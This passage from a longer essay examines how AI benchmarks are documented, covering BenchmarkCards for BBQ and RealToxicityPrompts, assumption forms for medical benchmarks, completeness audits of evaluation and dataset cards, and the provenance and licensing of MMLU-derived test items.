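Here are two examples of intended uses. A social media company is choosing between two models to draft English posts, and will pick the one whose drafts are toxic less often. A researcher is studying an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents, and wants to know whether it relies on stereotypes when the documents don't contain the answer.

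The company and the researcher can make the first choice from the methods entries. The company's model will write free text, so the company should look at RealToxicityPrompts. BBQ has a model answer questions about a short passage, and a model that does this well could still write insulting posts. The researcher should pick BBQ, because its ambiguous items closely resemble a document that doesn't contain the answer. Sokol and colleagues match the benchmarks to similar users in the same way. The less specific entries could mislead the researcher, since the RealToxicityPrompts card also mentions demographic groups.

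The cards are less helpful on whether the chosen benchmark is good enough. One of the two metrics for RealToxicityPrompts is the probability that a model produces toxic text at least once, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts. Suppose there are 25 attempts per prompt. If model A has an independent 2 percent chance of writing something toxic each time, whatever the prompt, its toxicity probability is

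$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40.$$

Suppose model B writes something toxic every time on 5 percent of the prompts and never on the rest. The company will show each user a single draft, and across all the prompts 5 percent of model B's drafts are toxic, compared with 2 percent of model A's. But model B's toxicity probability is only 0.05, so it looks much safer than model A, and the company would pick the wrong model. It should instead use the same prompts to calculate the share of single drafts that are toxic.

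The BBQ card has a problem with its calculation entry. It defines the bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that align with a social bias. On that definition, a model with no lean in either direction would score 50 percent. In the original BBQ paper, Parrish and colleagues rescale the share so that no lean scores 0, and for ambiguous items they also multiply by the error rate:

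$$s_{\text{AMB}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1 \right)$$

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" on 900 of 1,000 ambiguous items and gives the stereotyped answer on 60 of the other 100. The card's definition gives a bias score of 60 percent, while the paper's formula gives 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. A researcher who used the card's definition to score a model and then compared the result with the paper's published scores would be comparing different quantities.

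The limitations entries are more useful. For BBQ, the card lists US English and a restricted set of social biases. If the researcher's company is in India and caste is a concern, these limitations are a reason to doubt that BBQ is suitable. But the card's list of risks ends with "other protected groups", so the card doesn't settle whether caste is covered. To rule BBQ out for that purpose, the researcher has to look elsewhere in Sokol and colleagues' paper, where caste isn't among the characteristics listed for BBQ.

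The card's entry for RealToxicityPrompts warns of heavy reliance on automated toxicity detection and possible misclassification. The validation entry should show how serious these problems are, but it cites Perspective API, the tool that does the scoring, so the company has no independent check on the scores. The company could have people rate a sample of drafts from both models and compare their ratings with the tool's. The International Network recommends comparing any automated scoring with human judgement.

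I expected the out-of-scope entries to help most, which the template reserves for uses and interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark. For BBQ the entry is "Deploying models without addressing biases", and for RealToxicityPrompts it is using generated text without review or filtering. Both are bad ideas, but neither is a misreading of a score. A better entry for BBQ would be that a low bias score in question answering is not evidence about bias in stories or job advertisements.

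The earlier results on both cards come from old models, such as GPT-3 for RealToxicityPrompts, so neither the company nor the researcher can tell from them whether the benchmark still distinguishes between the models they are considering.

### Marking which assumptions hold

A different template, also called BenchmarkCards, includes a comparison with a particular use in the form itself. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose that designers answer a short list of factual questions about how their benchmark works. They do this once, without having to guess who will use it. Anyone considering the benchmark then marks whether each answer holds in their own setting. The user, who knows the setting, therefore looks for the conflicts, whereas Sokol and colleagues' out-of-scope field depends on what the designers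 can imagine.

The questions concern two kinds of assumption. Task assumptions are about the conversations, such as who writes the questions and whether there is one message or several. Outcome assumptions are about what happens because of the conversations, such as whether a patient follows the advice. Raman and colleagues express the test of a task assumption as the hypothesis

$$H_0: P_{\mathcal{B}} = P_{\mathcal{D}}$$

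where *P*<sub>B</sub> is the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the distribution in deployment. In practice, a company could collect a sample of patients' messages and compare them with the benchmark's prompts. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove the assumption, since the sample may be small or the comparison may look at the wrong features. Raman and colleagues accordingly treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. Finding a difference isn't always fatal either. Patients may make more spelling mistakes than physicians without changing the model's advice at all.

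No sample of conversations, however large, can settle an outcome assumption. For that, somebody has to observe what patients do afterwards.

Raman and colleagues fill in the form for a benchmark from a 2026 study of medical assistants for the general public. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led that study. Their answers fit the patient chatbot well:

| Question | Kind of assumption | Answer for the benchmark | Does it hold for the patient chatbot? |
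|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | None | Identifying the condition and the level of care | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience; three wrote the questions and four reviewed them | No. Patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partially. Patients may omit or misreport things |
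| Is there one message or several? | Task | One | No. Patients and the model go back and forth |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. The patient decides |
| What outcome is measured? | Outcome | How often the model selects the correct diagnosis or treatment | No. The result also depends on what patients do with the advice |

The form shows four clear mismatches and a partial one. A reader could miss any of them in a datasheet, where 24 years of clinical experience would look like a strength of the benchmark. The physicians' experience does improve the quality of their questions, but it also makes them unlike the questions of a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

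The company can address only one of the two kinds of assumption by changing the benchmark. It could collect patients' own descriptions and let the model ask follow-up questions, but rewriting the items would not show whether patients call an ambulance when the model tells them to. These mismatches mattered in the study, where models did far worse when working with members of the public than when answering the benchmark alone.

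The verdicts involve judgement. Raman and colleagues fill in a second form for medical licensing exams, with clinicians as the intended users. The examples in both benchmarks contain all the necessary information. The verdict on that assumption is "no" for clinicians, who have to gather facts as they go, and "partially" for patients. It's hard to see why patients, who may not know what to report, should get the milder verdict. No rule sets when a verdict should be "partially", so the written reason beside each verdict is more useful than the verdict.

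The first row needs the closest checking because it looks like a match. The benchmark and the chatbot both concern conditions and levels of care, but the form has no questions about which conditions the items include, how many items are emergencies, what language they are in, whether the reference answers are accurate, or which country's health system those answers are based on. Advice to see a pharmacist, for example, may be right in one country but useless in another. Sokol and colleagues' template has fields for language, size and validation, so an evaluator would do well to fill in both the form and the template.

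Suppose the company changes its plans so that a nurse types a full summary of each case and receives one recommendation. The single-message assumption then holds because of how the product works. The assumption that all the necessary information is present becomes plausible, but the company would have to read a sample of real summaries to find out whether nurses leave things out. Both assumptions would be marked "yes" on the form, so the form can't show this difference.

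Raman and colleagues consider the objection that their cards merely record what practitioners already know. They reply that people from many backgrounds use the same model for different tasks, so users won't all start with the same assumptions. They also argue that someone can know that patients write differently from physicians without knowing how much this matters compared with having several messages. They are right, but filling in a card doesn't show this either, because the form gives every row equal weight. Ranking the rows takes experiments with the model. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether filling in the cards leads to better decisions about deployment.

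## How complete, accurate and useful documentation is in practice

The company with the patient chatbot could look for contradictions only because the benchmark's makers had recorded who wrote the questions and what they measured. People who choose benchmarks often have much less information, and how much less depends on where they look and what researchers have counted as documentation.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

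The largest count covers the database behind Evaluation Cards, where Reuel and colleagues had gathered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations by June 4, 2026. The results covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7 percent.

To calculate the score, their software checks 28 fields for each benchmark, on matters such as its goal, scoring, intended uses and known limitations. A field scores 1 if it has content and 0 if it is empty. Some fields have several parts, and these score the share of parts with content, so two parts out of four earn 0.5. If *s(f, b)* is the score of field *f* for benchmark *b*, the benchmark's completeness is the plain average:

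$$C(b) = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{f} s(f, b)$$

A completeness of 10.7 percent is equivalent to having three of 28 fields filled in. Two fields, the score and the type of score, are filled in for every benchmark in the database, but neither describes what the benchmark measures.

The median is low mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card. A language model wrote those cards from the benchmarks' papers and web pages. Among the 118 benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with cards have a completeness of 93 percent, and the rest have 11 percent. If the whole database follows this pattern, almost every benchmark is close to one of those two figures, and the median falls in the larger group, which has no cards. Writing cards for another 107 benchmarks would then give just over half of them a card and raise the median from about 11 percent to about 93 percent, without any change to the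 benchmarks or their papers.

So the 10.7 percent figure is a better guide to what readers will find if they rely on the database alone than to how much of the necessary information a typical benchmark's makers have published. A benchmark with an excellent paper and no card would still score about 11 percent.

The highest score is currently 93 percent, or 26 of 28 fields, because two fields are empty for every benchmark. One is for a link to a plan published in advance, and the other is for whether the benchmark is still maintained. The benchmarks with cards therefore have nearly every field filled in, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a language model can fill in every field.

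The score measures whether each field has content, so weak content counts as much as strong content. For example, the circular validation entry on the RealToxicityPrompts card would earn the same full marks as a careful comparison with human judges. Contamination doesn't affect the score, because it can be recorded only in a free-text entry on limitations. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as proof of a good evaluation, which they call safetywashing. They give no grades or pass marks for this reason, though they concede that people may still misread the score.

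### Missing settings and single reports

The audit also covers results. To rerun a test, an evaluator needs to know how the model was set up. Reuel and colleagues look for at least the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For AI agents, they also look for the supporting software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the evaluation. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lack at least one of these details.

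Developers report fewer of the basic settings than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database has results from both the model's developer and an outsider. The developers' entries include neither of the two basic settings, while the outsiders' entries include an average of 16.6 percent of them. Some organisations may have published their settings somewhere the database didn't pick up. But reporting both settings is also a very low standard, since an evaluator who has them could still get a different score because of the prompt, the hardware or the random seed.

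A second report of the same score would offer some protection against an undocumented quirk in the first, but only one party has reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs. Where several organisations have scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's range in 94 of 181 cases. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent, and someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect a problem.

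I would treat the rate of disagreement with caution. Among all the pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 percent show a gap that large, so the rate depends heavily on which results are counted. The software also has to match different names for the same benchmark, which it did correctly for 77.4 percent of a sample of benchmark names. A second report will seem to be missing if the software splits one benchmark into two, and scores will seem to disagree if it merges two benchmarks into one. Both headline figures could therefore be somewhat too high.

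### Dataset cards on the sharing sites

Hugging Face hosted 6,758 datasets of all kinds in July 2022, and only 28.5 percent had a documentation card with anything in it, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). By March 2023 the site had more than three times as many datasets, but *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that the share with a card was only slightly higher, at 30.9 percent (7,433 cards).

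Yang and colleagues checked whether each dataset card had text under the five headings that Hugging Face recommends. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 percent did, compared with 7.9 percent of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Documented datasets accounted for 95.0 percent of all downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but popular datasets also have more people to write it and more reason to do so. Even on the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up just 2.1 percent of the text.

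Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined a smaller sample of 321 cards more closely. Two of them read the cards and judged whether the text under each subheading fit that subheading. Ten of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57 percent of the cards. Only 18 percent of the cards identified who produced the source material, and 12 percent identified who labelled it.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, went beyond Hugging Face. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four sharing sites and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the documentation of each, skipping any that didn't apply. Very few of the 100 datasets passed 50 percent. (The paper went online in 2025, but the authors had presented it at a conference in 2023, so its data is about as old as the other two studies'.)

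The two studies set very different standards, which helps explain why most of the popular datasets on Hugging Face had every section filled in while very few popular datasets had documentation that answered half the questions. Yang and colleagues required only a sentence under each of five headings, whereas Rondina and colleagues looked for particular facts. Rondina and colleagues also read only the web page where people download the data, so they counted anything that appeared solely in an accompanying paper as missing. GSM8K has an informative paper but no official datasheet, so it would probably have scored poorly.

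Rondina and colleagues found that the documentation answered some of the 39 questions much more often than others. It described tasks people had already used the dataset for in 95 percent of cases, and what each entry was in 92 percent. It gave the dates of collection in only 19 percent of cases and named a use to avoid in 2 percent. None of the datasets had a list of corrections.

All three studies describe dataset-sharing sites as they were several years ago, and most of the datasets were probably for training models, so the studies are weak evidence of how complete benchmark documentation is today. But in all three, dataset creators readily described what the data contained and seldom explained how it was collected or when it should not be used. These omissions make it harder to check a benchmark, because a stated limit or a problem with how the data was collected is the most common reason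 to rule one out.

### What benchmark papers contain

A benchmark's own paper is usually a better source than a web page. Bean and colleagues used such papers to review 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". This left 2,189 articles. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, after comparing its decisions with human ones on 50 articles. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, dropped the unsuitable ones, and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the rest.

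| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Takes items from an earlier benchmark | 42.6% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |

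These figures are far better than 10.7 percent, which supports the idea that a lot of information exists but never reaches the databases. They probably overstate how well benchmarks as a whole are documented, though, because papers at leading conferences have been through review, and many benchmarks have no such paper.

The definitions are useful even when people disagree with them, because the reader can see which meaning the benchmark's makers had in mind and compare it with the intended use. Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8 percent of the defined phenomena, such as "harmlessness", have no agreed meaning.

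If a benchmark takes its items from an earlier one, its own paper may not explain who wrote them or why, so the reader has to go back to the source. It's hard to say exactly how common this is because the reported figures conflict. The results section gives 42.6 percent for items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2 percent for human exams and other existing material, but the recommendations give 38.2 percent for earlier benchmarks and human exams together. This is a small slip in a careful paper, but a summary could easily repeat it.

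The lack of statistical tests is the easiest gap for a reader to fill, because the score and the number of items are enough to work out a rough margin of error.

The 53.4 percent figure for validity evidence needs the most care, because it also shows only whether a paper presented any evidence. Bean and colleagues include authors who suggested that their design better captured what users want, which is closer to an argument than a test. The share of papers with strong evidence must therefore be lower.

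The reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Two of them independently answered the questions for 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement, on a scale that corrects for lucky matches, was 0.524. For a question with *k* possible answers, the scale (called the Brennan–Prediger kappa) is

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where *p* is the share of papers that both reviewers answered in the same way. On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means they agreed about 76 percent of the time, so roughly one paper in four would get a different answer from a different reviewer. With five possible answers, they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out over 445 papers, so the overall shares are more trustworthy than the verdict on any one benchmark.

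Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues had similar trouble with a more demanding form of assessment in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*. They applied standards from data curation, the profession of looking after data so that others can use it later, to the documentation of 25 machine-learning datasets. Some terms meant different things in the two fields, the criteria left a lot of room for interpretation, and it was hard to decide how much documentation the creators were responsible for. People can agree on how many fields are filled in, which is partly why that measure is popular.

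### Are the entries correct?

Very few studies check whether documentation is accurate. For benchmarks, the closest thing is a survey by Sokol and colleagues, who used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to draft 100 BenchmarkCards from published papers, then emailed the papers' authors to ask whether the cards were correct.

Benchmark authors sent 25 responses. Ten authors said everything on their card was correct or needed only minor changes, such as a new web link. Corrections addressed errors such as wrong dataset sizes, misdescribed methods and sources, and confusion over whether people or a model had done the labelling. Some authors thought the listed risks didn't apply to their benchmark.

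Sokol and colleagues conclude that the authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy. With 10 clean cards out of 25, I initially found that hard to accept, but it may be fair if you count entries instead of cards. The template has 30 fields. Suppose each is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others. For 40 percent of cards to have no errors,

$$q^{30} = 0.4, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.97.$$

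A model that gets 97 percent of the entries right will still make a mistake on most of its cards. Whether that matters depends on which entry is wrong. The researcher who wanted to use BBQ could tolerate an outdated link, but a wrong definition of the bias score would invalidate the comparison with published results.

Newer models would presumably make fewer of these slips. The sample is also small, and the authors who replied may differ from those who didn't. More fundamentally, authors can check a card only against what they know about their benchmark, and they may not know about its faults.

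*Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes the later system that produced the cards in the Evaluation Cards database, which also does some checking. The software first collects a benchmark's paper, its Hugging Face page and its entry in Unitxt, a library of evaluation code. A language model writes the card from this material, then splits the card into short statements about details such as the number of items, so that each can be checked separately.

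For each statement, the software searches the source material by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and a language model ranks the passages it finds. A tool called FactReasoner then compares the statement with the best passages and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the sources support the statement, a score near 0 means they contradict it, and a score around 0.5 means they don't settle it. Statements with low scores go to a person for correction, or back to a language model, which rewrites the entry using only the relevant passages.

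This process could catch the wrong definition on the BBQ card, because the correct formula is in the BBQ paper. It can't catch an error in the paper itself, because it only compares a summary with its sources. For example, a card that repeated GSM8K's estimated error rate would pass even if the estimate was wrong. Someone still has to check the sources against the benchmark.

A statement can also pass the check and still mislead. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions on Portuguese. A card that lists only Portuguese as its language would pass, because the sources mention Portuguese. They suggest adding a separate check for missing information. They don't report how many errors the existing check catches, so readers can't tell from their paper how far to trust a card that has passed.

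### Do the entries help?

Sokol and colleagues also interviewed ten people who use benchmarks, most of them PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. They asked how each person finds and chooses benchmarks and what makes this difficult, then showed them an example card and asked whether it would have helped.

Most thought it would. They liked having the information in one place, and several found the sections on methods and validation especially helpful. But more than half, without prompting, wanted an example item and a proper comparison with similar benchmarks. The card had no example item and only listed similar benchmarks by name. The students in the dataset diaries had also found it hard to judge one dataset without seeing others. An example item quickly shows details that "QA pairs with contexts" leaves vague, such as how long the passage is and what a correct answer looks like.

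One participant said that reading the overview and the description of the data "would be enough for me to decide". That is probably enough to choose between BBQ and RealToxicityPrompts, but not to discover that the toxicity metric can give the wrong model the better score. Another participant, who worked on chemistry data, went straight to the validation entry because they didn't trust chemistry labels from people outside the field.

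That participant's concern is common among specialists. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts while adapting the datasheet for health data in *Healthsheet*. The experts wanted clearer descriptions of the variables, an account of how people had assigned the labels, and the rules for who was included in the data. One asked whether a dataset defined a heart attack by blood test or by symptoms, because the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities. The same question applies to a medical benchmark, where the definition determines which of the chatbot's answers count as correct. A general-purpose template has a box for labelling, but the person filling it in may not realise that doctors need to know the definition.

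How people use a form is stronger evidence than their opinions of it. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an experiment, also published as a paper in 2021, in which Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers the same assignment. In the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received 171 photographs of faces, described as a sample of the available training data, and spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use them.

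Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 89 percent appeared to show white people and 71 percent men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which described the imbalance and stated that the people in the pictures had not necessarily consented. Seven of these 11 raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer in the datasheet group never opened it and mentioned no ethical problems, even when asked directly.

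The result is encouraging but could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up either way, random assignment would still put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time. A repeat of the experiment would need roughly 40 engineers in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference of this size.

The test also favoured the datasheet, because Boyd filled it in herself and made sure it disclosed two of the problems she had planted. Only 2 percent of popular datasets carry a warning against some use, which suggests that real datasheets often disclose less. Boyd measured whether engineers noticed ethical problems in one set of training data. She didn't ask them to choose between datasets, and she didn't score whether they made the right decision.

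None of these studies tests whether documentation leads people to choose the better benchmark. The DataScout experiment and Raman and colleagues' work on their form don't test this either.

Researchers could test directly whether benchmark cards help people choose a suitable benchmark. They would need several models whose performance in a real job they had already measured, and several benchmarks that rank those models differently. They would describe the job to a few hundred people, give half of them the benchmarks' cards and the other half only the usual papers and web pages, and ask everyone to choose a benchmark. A choice would be better the closer the benchmark's ranking was to the models' ranking on the job. Measuring performance on the job would be the expensive part, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a test.

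### Would rules or automation close the gaps?

One reply is that these gaps are only missing documents, and that people choosing benchmarks would have what they need if dataset-sharing sites and conferences required documentation, or if software wrote it.

Some good evidence supports requiring documentation. Rondina and colleagues found that when a site builds a field into its description of each dataset, the field is usually filled in. All 25 datasets from the site OpenML had information about missing values, while none of the 25 from Hugging Face did. All the OpenML datasets also had a licence or terms of use, compared with 48 percent of those from Hugging Face. Creators would have little trouble supplying a benchmark's version number or number of items if a site required them.

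Hugging Face's template has had less encouraging results. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues describe the site as enforcing the template, because every card they sampled had all the main headings. Yet only 9 percent of the sections on considerations for using the data had any content. The site was also hosting thousands of datasets with no card at all, so this isn't quite a test of a strict rule. A site that refused to publish a benchmark until each section had some text would end up with fuller cards.

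A rule requiring dataset cards would give creators a reason to fill them in, but not a reason to do it well. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that many creators have too little incentive to document their datasets. They note that the original datasheets proposal had 574 citations at the time, but only a few of the citing papers included a datasheet. Even when people have to cover a subject they would rather skip, they can paste in a standard paragraph. Hofmann and colleagues cite a study of model cards, the equivalent documents for AI models, in which only 14 percent mentioned risks, and 96 percent of those used identical text.

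Automation is more promising for some of the gaps. A program that writes cards from existing papers can raise completeness from 11 to 93 percent and give readers a useful summary of a long paper, provided they check the entries that matter. It can't recover a temperature setting that nobody wrote down, but the software that runs a test already has its settings and could save them with the score. If organisations published those records, results that lack a basic setting, now 96.5 percent of the total, could become rare without anyone filling in a form.

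Evidence about validity, however, often doesn't exist yet. Nearly half of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered none. If nobody has made a comparison with human judges, there is no result for a form or program to extract.

Software that writes documentation can also miss problems that researchers would find by writing it themselves. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe how a team of researchers wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models. The researchers had to examine the collection to answer the datasheet's questions, and found several thousand duplicated books and a heavy skew towards certain genres. A program that summarised existing descriptions of BookCorpus would not have needed to compare the books with one another.

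## Tracing where the test items came from

Tracing test items, like writing the BookCorpus datasheet, means going back to the originals, because a benchmark's own paper often covers only the last stage of the items' history. Suppose the company with the patient chatbot has seen good scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It then finds good scores on the health questions in a newer benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and wants to know whether these are new evidence.

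A provenance check has eight steps:

1. Find the original source of the items, such as an exam, a textbook or a person paid to write them. The website that hosts the benchmark is seldom the source.
2. Find the rule by which the makers selected items, and what they threw away.
3. Find out who wrote or labelled the items and reference answers, and what those people knew about the subject.
4. List the edits, including rewording, translation and new answer options.
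5. Check whether any items came from an earlier benchmark. If so, repeat the first four steps for that benchmark.
6. Identify the version, and look for later corrections or a withdrawal.
7. Read the licence, and check that it applies to the data as well as the code.
8. Identify the exact copy that produced the score.

Edits to a dataset are easy to overlook, but Chapman and colleagues warn that processing before release can unduly affect machine learning that relies on the data. A licence does not change what a score means, but it may determine whether the company can run the test or publish the result.

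### Recording a lineage

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard model for provenance records. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file of questions. An activity is something that uses or produces entities, such as filtering the questions. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Links between the parts record which file derives from which, and who did the work.

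Two papers supply most of the record for MMLU-Pro. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, made a harder descendant, because most of the leading models had bunched together at 86 to 87 percent on the original. Here is the lineage in PROV's terms:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agents |
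|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting questions | Free online practice questions for exams, university course questions, questions for readers of Oxford University Press books, items from an earlier dataset called ETHICS | MMLU, with 15,908 four-option questions | Graduate and undergraduate students |
| Removing easy questions | 13,937 MMLU questions | 8,051 questions | MMLU-Pro's makers, using eight small language models |
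| Adding questions | Problems from the website stemez.com and from two earlier datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench | A larger pool of questions | MMLU-Pro's makers, with GPT-4-Turbo |
| Adding wrong options | The larger pool | Questions with up to ten options | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Reviewing | The expanded questions | MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions | Human experts, with Gemini-1.5-Pro flagging doubtful options |

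Software can use a PROV record to trace lineage from one file to the next, but the record can still be wrong because a false entry can be correctly formatted.

### What the company learns about MMLU-Pro

All of MMLU-Pro's questions on health, law, history and philosophy come from MMLU. The company's second benchmark therefore has no new health questions, only a harder selection of the old ones with extra wrong options. A third benchmark, described in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), might not add much either. It is built partly from real and mock questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MMLU's medical questions include practice questions for the same exam. Good scores on all three would be weaker evidence than good scores on three independent benchmarks, because these may share questions and they test much the same knowledge.

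In engineering, by contrast, about 93 percent of MMLU-Pro's questions come from stemez.com, so when a model scores lower in engineering on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, the drop mostly reflects new questions. GPT-4o scored 55.0 percent in engineering on MMLU-Pro and 72.6 percent overall. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the stemez.com questions, which need long derivations.

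The selection rule also affects coverage. Wang and colleagues dropped an MMLU question if more than four of their eight small models answered it correctly, which removed 42 percent of the questions overall, 60 percent of those on business and 16 percent of those on math. This is a sensible way to make a test harder, but a poor way to choose questions for testing the patient chatbot. The chatbot has to get obvious heart attacks right, and a question about one would probably have been dropped as too easy.

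The same rule tends to keep faulty questions. If MMLU's reference answer is wrong, a model that knows the right answer gets no credit, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. If every question with a wrong reference answer survived, their share of the MMLU questions would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{13{,}937}{8{,}051} \approx 1.73.$$

Wang and colleagues had experts review the questions, which should have undone much of this. The reviewers found 350 wrong answers among the MMLU questions and 483 among those from stemez.com. They also found 1,953 options on MMLU questions that were marked wrong but were right. Most of these came from the steps in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote new options, so the editing also introduced errors. The reviewers corrected or removed what they found, but only an item audit can show how much they missed.

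MMLU-Pro dates from 2024, but the questions it took from MMLU were on the public web by 2020. The wrong options it added don't change those questions or their right answers. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the models of 2020 had not memorised MMLU's exact questions, noting that most came from PDFs or websites with the answers on a separate page. They promised a list of sources so that later models would be less likely to encounter the questions.

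A list of that kind won't include every copy. In *Is data leakage of MMLU possible?*, a Hugging Face discussion, one user searched the web for an MMLU question about Lewis acids and found many results. The user checked one link against a file of "contaminated links" that developers could exclude from training, and it wasn't there. This check covered only one question and one link, so it doesn't show how widespread the problem is. Provenance can show that an item could have been in a model's training data, but finding out whether it was requires other tests. Services such as the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* accept benchmarks from the public for one such test.

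The company can trace some items further than others. TheoremQA and SciBench have their own papers, so the company could follow those questions further back. For the stemez.com problems, it has a web address. For MMLU, it knows what kinds of sources the students used, but MMLU's files don't list sources for individual questions, so the company can't look up who wrote a health question or whether the medical advice behind the answer is still current.

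A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show where its questions came from. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) describes a test that shares MMLU's name and format, but its questions came from online materials for Turkish high schools, not from translating MMLU. MMLU-Robust does derive from MMLU, by way of MMLU-Pro. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes how researchers made it by adding still more wrong options to MMLU-Pro, to study what happens inside a model as questions get harder. Some of its questions have now been through at least three rounds of selection or editing, each for a different purpose.

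### Which copy produced the score?

Hendrycks and colleagues reported 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042, and Wang and colleagues started from 13,937. In the original paper, five development questions for each of 57 subjects, 1,540 validation questions and 14,079 test questions add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total.

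These differences are probably harmless for most purposes. If a model scores 88 percent on 14,042 questions, removing 105 of them could raise its score by at most 0.7 points, and only if it had got all 105 wrong. But most leading models were within about a point of each other on MMLU in 2024, so a difference this small could change their ranking.

A file hash would show whether two evaluators had used the same copy. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files give the same string, and changing a single reference answer gives a different one. If an evaluator publishes the test file's hash with the score, anyone with a copy can check whether it matches. A mismatch is less informative, because saving the same questions in a different order or format also changes the hash.

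A digital signature also links the file to a person or organisation. The benchmark's makers sign the file with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The reader still needs an independent reason to believe the key belongs to the makers.

Both methods identify a file without assessing its quality. A signed copy of the swine flu spreadsheet would still have its coordinates swapped. A hash can confirm that the file the company inspected is the one used to produce the score, but it can't show that MMLU-Pro suits a patient chatbot.

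In PROV's terms, the score is a separate entity with its own provenance, produced by running a particular model on a particular file with particular scoring code. The cards by Reuel and colleagues cover part of this history, including which model a label refers to, since different reports may use "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Their benchmark families don't show where the items came from, because the members of a family may share only a subject or a method.

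### How licences get lost

The best evidence on how provenance records go missing comes from research on licences by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In its first audit, reported in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. The researchers gathered each dataset's licence information from its paper and from GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

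The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The auditors reduced that to 31 percent by checking the creators' papers and pages, so many of the missing licences did exist.

Mahari and colleagues also found that the sites' licence information was too permissive in 16 to 29 percent of cases. On Hugging Face the figure was 27 percent, or 505 datasets, but these cases vary widely in seriousness. For 217 of them, the site listed no licence, although the creators had limited the data to non-commercial or academic use. For another 164, the site listed a commercial licence, but the auditors couldn't find any licence for the data. For 122, the site listed the data as commercially usable although the creators had restricted it.

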